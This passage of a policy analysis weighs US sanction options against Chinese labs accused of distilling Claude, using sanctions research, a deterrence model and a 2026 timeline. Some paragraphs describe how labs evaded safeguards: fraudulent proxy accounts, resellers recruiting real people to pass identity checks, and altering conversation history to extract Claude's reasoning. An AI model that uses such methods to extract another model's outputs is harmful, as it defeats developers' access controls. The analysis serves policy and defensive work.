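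The ministry does not appear to have named any of these companies, but the charge is plausible. Chinese labs publish many of their best models, and some of the licences, including the one for DeepSeek's R1, allow distillation. An American company that uses such a model as its licence permits is not misappropriating anything and does not need false accounts. The ministry's point is a good answer to anyone in Washington who calls all distillation theft, but not to the complaint about fraud.

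The ministry also argued that leading Chinese and American models came out at around the same time, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Similar release dates are weak evidence of independent work, because a lab can add distilled answers late in training.

Nine days later, on 5 August, China barred six American entities from all dealings with Chinese people and organisations. The six had helped with US sanctions over Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). China has therefore already punished organisations for this kind of assistance. But the ministry was responding to other US measures, not the dispute over AI, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The US telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security had blacklisted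 more than 40 Chinese entities on 31 July.

The ministry's next statement on AI came on 20 October, the day after the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Google theft. The ministry first objected to an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI. It then condemned the sanctions as a "malicious act", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' official talks on AI. It did not repeat the charge that American companies distil Chinese models, which would have been irrelevant to a case about copied files.

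In November China objected to the new American rule on rented chips. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for American law applied abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

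China does not appear to have taken any measure aimed specifically at the October sanctions by early December. It answered the Homeland Security blacklist in only five days, so procedure is unlikely to explain the delay. The October targets were small, and few banks or cloud companies in China would have had to choose between obeying American and Chinese law because of them. Many more would have to if OFAC blocked Alibaba.

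## What do the choice and timing of a sanction signal?

If OFAC blocked Alibaba, other Chinese labs would try to work out what Alibaba had done wrong, whether they were next and how to avoid the same treatment. They would look at which law the government had used, what officials had said and when they had acted. A sanction can be lawful and costly for the target but change nobody's behaviour if the labs draw the wrong lesson from it.

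### Why it has to pay to stop

A lab that is deciding whether to keep distilling weighs what it gains against the extra risk of a sanction. In a simple model, it stops only if

*(p − q) × C > B*

where *B* is the value of continuing, *C* is the cost of a sanction, *p* is the chance of a sanction if the lab continues, and *q* is the chance if it stops.

Suppose distillation is worth $200 million to a lab and a full freeze would cost it $1 billion. If the lab expects a 40 percent chance of a freeze if it keeps distilling and 30 percent if it stops, stopping saves it only $100 million on average, so it continues. If officials could convince the lab that stopping would rule out a freeze, stopping would save it $400 million on average and the lab would stop, even though the threatened freeze had become no more likely and no harsher. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *Arms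 and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a matching promise not to carry it out if the target complies.

Chinese labs have reason to think *q* is high, because officials in Washington also worry about the labs' work for the Chinese military and about competition with American developers. Closing the fraudulent accounts would resolve neither concern.

### What research says about threats

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. The figure was about half when the sanctioning government wanted only a modest policy change. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In most of the others, he thought military force had decided the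 outcome or the target had never given in.

Counts like these can miss threats that worked, because no sanction is imposed when a target gives in early. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) examined American disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules. Many ended at the threat stage, and targets conceded more in those cases than after the United States had imposed sanctions. This doesn't mean threats are more persuasive than sanctions, because targets that are willing to give in tend to do so when threatened, and only the most determined are left to be sanctioned. A lab that has ignored several months of threats is probably one of the determined ones.

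A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that governments never carried out. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat and colleagues (2013) used data from this project to test which factors are reliably associated with success. The two most reliable were severe costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution. Neither is guaranteed when the target is an AI lab. No ally appears to have sanctioned anyone for AI theft, and a lab that raises its money in yuan may lose little from a dollar freeze.

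A threat is also more believable if the sender loses something by making it or by abandoning it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called these sinking costs and tying hands. Blacklisting a lab sinks a cost because American suppliers lose sales at once, while publishing a deadline ties a president's hands because letting it pass would be embarrassing. A minister who tells a television interviewer that sanctions are possible sinks very little cost and is still largely free to back down.

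Targets also watch what happens to others. Peterson (2013) found in *Sending a Message* that countries were more likely to give in to an American threat if the United States had recently sanctioned another country that resisted, and less likely if it had recently backed down.

There is less evidence on terms for removal, but one OFAC case shows how they can work. In April 2018 OFAC blocked the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. Within weeks the Treasury said that Rusal could obtain relief if he gave up control. He cut his stake in its parent company from about 70 percent to below 45 percent, and in January 2019 OFAC took the companies off the list but kept him on it. Outsiders could check the new shareholdings, but it would be much harder to check a lab's promise to stop training on Claude's answers.

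Most of this research concerns governments, not companies. A lab may care more about money than a government does, but it also has to consider what Beijing would think if the lab gave in to Washington.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In late August 2015, about a month before President Xi was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that American officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacked trade secrets. The new cyber-sanctions order allowed the Treasury to act at once. Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, for several days of talks, and the administration held the sanctions back. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of business secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage.

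The security company FireEye then measured a large fall in intrusions. Its report *Red Line Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that it believed operated from China or otherwise served Chinese interests. The number of networks they compromised fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the decline had begun by mid-2014, well before the threat and even before the order that made it possible. FireEye pointed to several possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking groups, and American measures such as the May 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting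 the next day.

The threat of sanctions therefore can't explain most of the measured fall. It better explains the public promise, which Beijing made within weeks of the news reports. But the promise didn't last. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, and that December prosecutors charged two members of APT10, the group behind the Cloud Hopper thefts.

The 2015 threat still had several advantages as a signal. U.S. officials objected to theft for commercial gain, not spying in general, so Beijing could comply without ending its intelligence work. The officials also had a legal power ready to use, and Xi's visit served as a deadline. The Chinese government could give orders to many of the hackers because they worked for the army or the security ministry. It has less direct control over a private lab that buys access to Claude from a reseller.

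### What each law would tell a lab

The choice of legal authority affects what a lab thinks it has to stop doing:

| Legal basis | The accusation | What a lab might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| New order on AI | misappropriating American frontier AI | stop covert copying |
| Cyber-sanctions order | malicious cyber-enabled activity | stop using false accounts, or perhaps just hide them better |
| PAIPA | significant theft of trade secrets | avoid hidden reasoning and stolen files, but keep collecting ordinary answers |
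| Entity List | acting against US security or foreign policy | possibly nothing, if it thinks the real reason is its military customers or its success |

The cyber-sanctions order would be quicker to use, but OFAC has used it against so many kinds of conduct that a lab would learn very little from the programme's name. This is partly why Just Security prefers a new order.

Officials can make up for some of this in the announcement. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot under the cyber-sanctions order, it could publish the number of false accounts, explain why honest customers were not at risk, and list the conditions for removal. The wording of the legal finding would still matter, because Moonshot's lawyers would have to answer it in a petition or in court.

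If the government sanctioned a lab under PAIPA for collecting Claude's ordinary answers and a court then held that those answers were not trade secrets, other labs might take the ruling as permission to distil. Losing a case over hidden reasoning would do less damage, because the ruling would not affect the complaint about fraud.

### A sanction in three phases

Just Security's plan is meant to increase the pressure gradually:

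1. **Trade blacklist.** BIS adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuses licences to supply them. A narrow exception protects discussions about AI safety.
2. **Intermediate measures.** The president signs a new emergency order and bars American cloud companies from renting the labs computing power for training. OFAC blocks individual executives, researchers and engineers who took part in the campaigns, along with the operators of the proxy services. The government also puts the labs on its investment and military-company lists.
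3. **Full blocking.** OFAC blocks any lab that has not changed its conduct. It can then turn to foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that help the lab.

According to a Just Security article, blocking the labs without warning would risk Chinese retaliation and waste the bargaining power of holding a harsher penalty in reserve. The article says "the object is to change conduct, not simply punish it," and recommends basing each step on documented conduct rather than on rivalry with China, with clear terms for removal.

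The second phase's use of the two military lists fits badly with that advice. A lab could not get off those lists by ending its distillation, so listing it raises *q* in the model above and gives it less reason to stop. The government could avoid this by using the military lists only for labs with proven military work and announcing those listings separately.

The plan also has no timetable. It would be more credible if the government gave the labs a date, such as 90 days after the blacklisting, and said what it would measure on that date.

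### Would slow steps give too much warning?

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength rather than tighten them gradually, because delay gives the target time to adapt. Just Security's own account of chip controls supports this. Chinese companies responded to each new restriction by stockpiling chips, smuggling them, renting them abroad or setting up front companies. A blacklisted lab that knew a freeze might come next would have months to move its dollars, find a non-American cloud provider and transfer contracts to a new subsidiary.

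How much advance warning matters depends on what the sanction is meant to take away. A lab can move money in a day, but it can't stockpile future access to American customers, investors or dollar payments. Those would be Alibaba's main losses, and advance warning would do little to reduce them. But warning could defeat the purpose of sanctioning a lab with one large American cloud contract.

Warning targets is also the only way a threat can work without a sanction being imposed. The first phase's bigger weakness is that it may be too mild to make the later phases believable. Zhipu was still distilling Claude long after BIS blacklisted it, and other labs could conclude that Washington blacklists companies and then takes no further action. To avoid that impression, a president could sign the emergency order on the same day as the first listings but delay its penalties until the deadline.

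### Does copying pay too well to deter?

Just Security argues that labs distil because they gain a lot and risk almost nothing. Uren accepts that the rewards are high but doubts that Washington can do much about distillation, because it draws on a large grey market that also serves Chinese students, professors and programmers. Resellers offer them access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. When forged documents don't get past an identity check, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass it. Some resellers also sell records of customers' conversations to model makers.

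This is a strong argument against trying to close the grey market, but a weaker one against sanctioning labs. A reseller may have only its accounts to lose, while Alibaba has a lot at stake in the United States. Uren himself thinks action against specific companies would be a more promising deterrent, but he doesn't expect the Trump administration to risk its relations with Beijing for it.

Sanctions may therefore deter Alibaba even if they don't deter a smaller lab with few dollars. Nobody outside the labs can reliably estimate *B*, so it is hard to say how large a penalty would be enough.

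The grey market complicates the terms for removal. If the government demanded only that a lab close its false accounts, the lab could comply and buy conversation records from resellers instead, so the demand would have to cover purchased records too. Anthropic could report whether suspicious traffic had fallen, but a fall might mean only that the lab was hiding it better. Checking compliance could also take a long time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared searching for unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

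Developers can make deterrence easier by reducing what a lab gains from each request. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic strengthened the separation between its models and stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped labs extract Claude's reasoning. If such defences lower *B*, a smaller or less certain penalty may be enough to deter labs.

### Mixed signals in 2026

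In a memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to IAPS, it also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

The memorandum was therefore fairly clear about the offence but vague about the penalty. It committed the government only to share information, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold offenders accountable. IAPS urged the White House to state publicly which legal powers it intended to use. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren compared the promised steps to the ineffective measures taken against Chinese intellectual-property theft over the previous 20 years, and noted that the memorandum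 did not mention chip controls. President Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing three weeks after the memorandum.

The State Department was more specific in private. According to Just Security, on 24 April it told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. Alibaba was not named, and the campaign that Anthropic attributes to it, which had begun two days earlier, continued for weeks. Anthropic's later counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek were also much higher than its first ones. Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, but there is no sign in its figures that the April warnings worked.

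Reuters reported on 16 June that a committee of several government departments had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to the Entity List. The administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to an American researcher quoted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026).

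The committee had approved the listings in 2025, before the three developers complained in February 2026, so the delay was not a decision to forgive distillation. A lab could still infer from the delay that the trade truce took priority. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal" for relations between the two countries. Peterson's findings suggest that other targets would take later threats less seriously.

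The next threats came in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Bessent said of foreign developers who steal from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". Neither Bessent nor Kratsios, who accused Moonshot by name, appears to have set a deadline or said how Moonshot could avoid a sanction.

Bessent's message was less clear because Axios had reported the day before that the administration was considering a ban on all Chinese open models. Officials later distanced themselves from the report. Such a ban would have hurt honest labs as much as those that copied, so it would have given no lab a reason to behave better.

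From then until early December, the government took several steps against Chinese AI, but few had much to do with distillation:

| Date | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, published 19 October | Homeland Security tells civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products | risk to sensitive information |
| 9 September | NSA, CISA and FBI name six labs in an advisory | distillation |
| 19 October | State Department sanctions five entities under PAIPA | theft of Google's trade secrets |
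| 16 November | BIS announces its rule on rented chips | Chinese access to computing power |
| 25 November | BIS adds seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List | risk of chip diversion |

EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) dates the Homeland Security order to 24 July, but TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* says the notice became public only on 19 October. The order could not influence DeepSeek while the company did not know about it. It became public on the same day as the PAIPA sanctions, and in the statement that Xinhua reported, the ministry combined the two measures in one complaint about American suppression, although they had different purposes.

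The October sanctions sent a clearer message, but mainly to founders and investors who might profit from secrets an employee had taken. The labs accused of distillation learned only that the government was willing to use PAIPA against Chinese companies. The government imposed the sanctions about three weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), so good relations between the two leaders did not rule out a small sanction.

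In November the administration went further. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported the chip rule two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for another summit. The week after the summit, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not say they had done so. These companies were intermediaries, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have been added to the list by early December.

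Beijing may not see these steps as warnings to its labs. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials attribute the latest restrictions partly to divisions within the administration. If they are right, their best response is to appeal to Trump and the friendlier members of his team, rather than tell the labs to stop.

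The summits of 2015 and 2026 also served different purposes. In 2015 Washington held back sanctions and received a promise about hacking. In 2026 it held back the DeepSeek listing to protect a truce over tariffs and rare earths, and China does not appear to have promised anything about distillation in return. The truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and BIS listed DeepSeek the next day, other labs would probably attribute the listing to the trade dispute, even if the notice described every fraudulent account.
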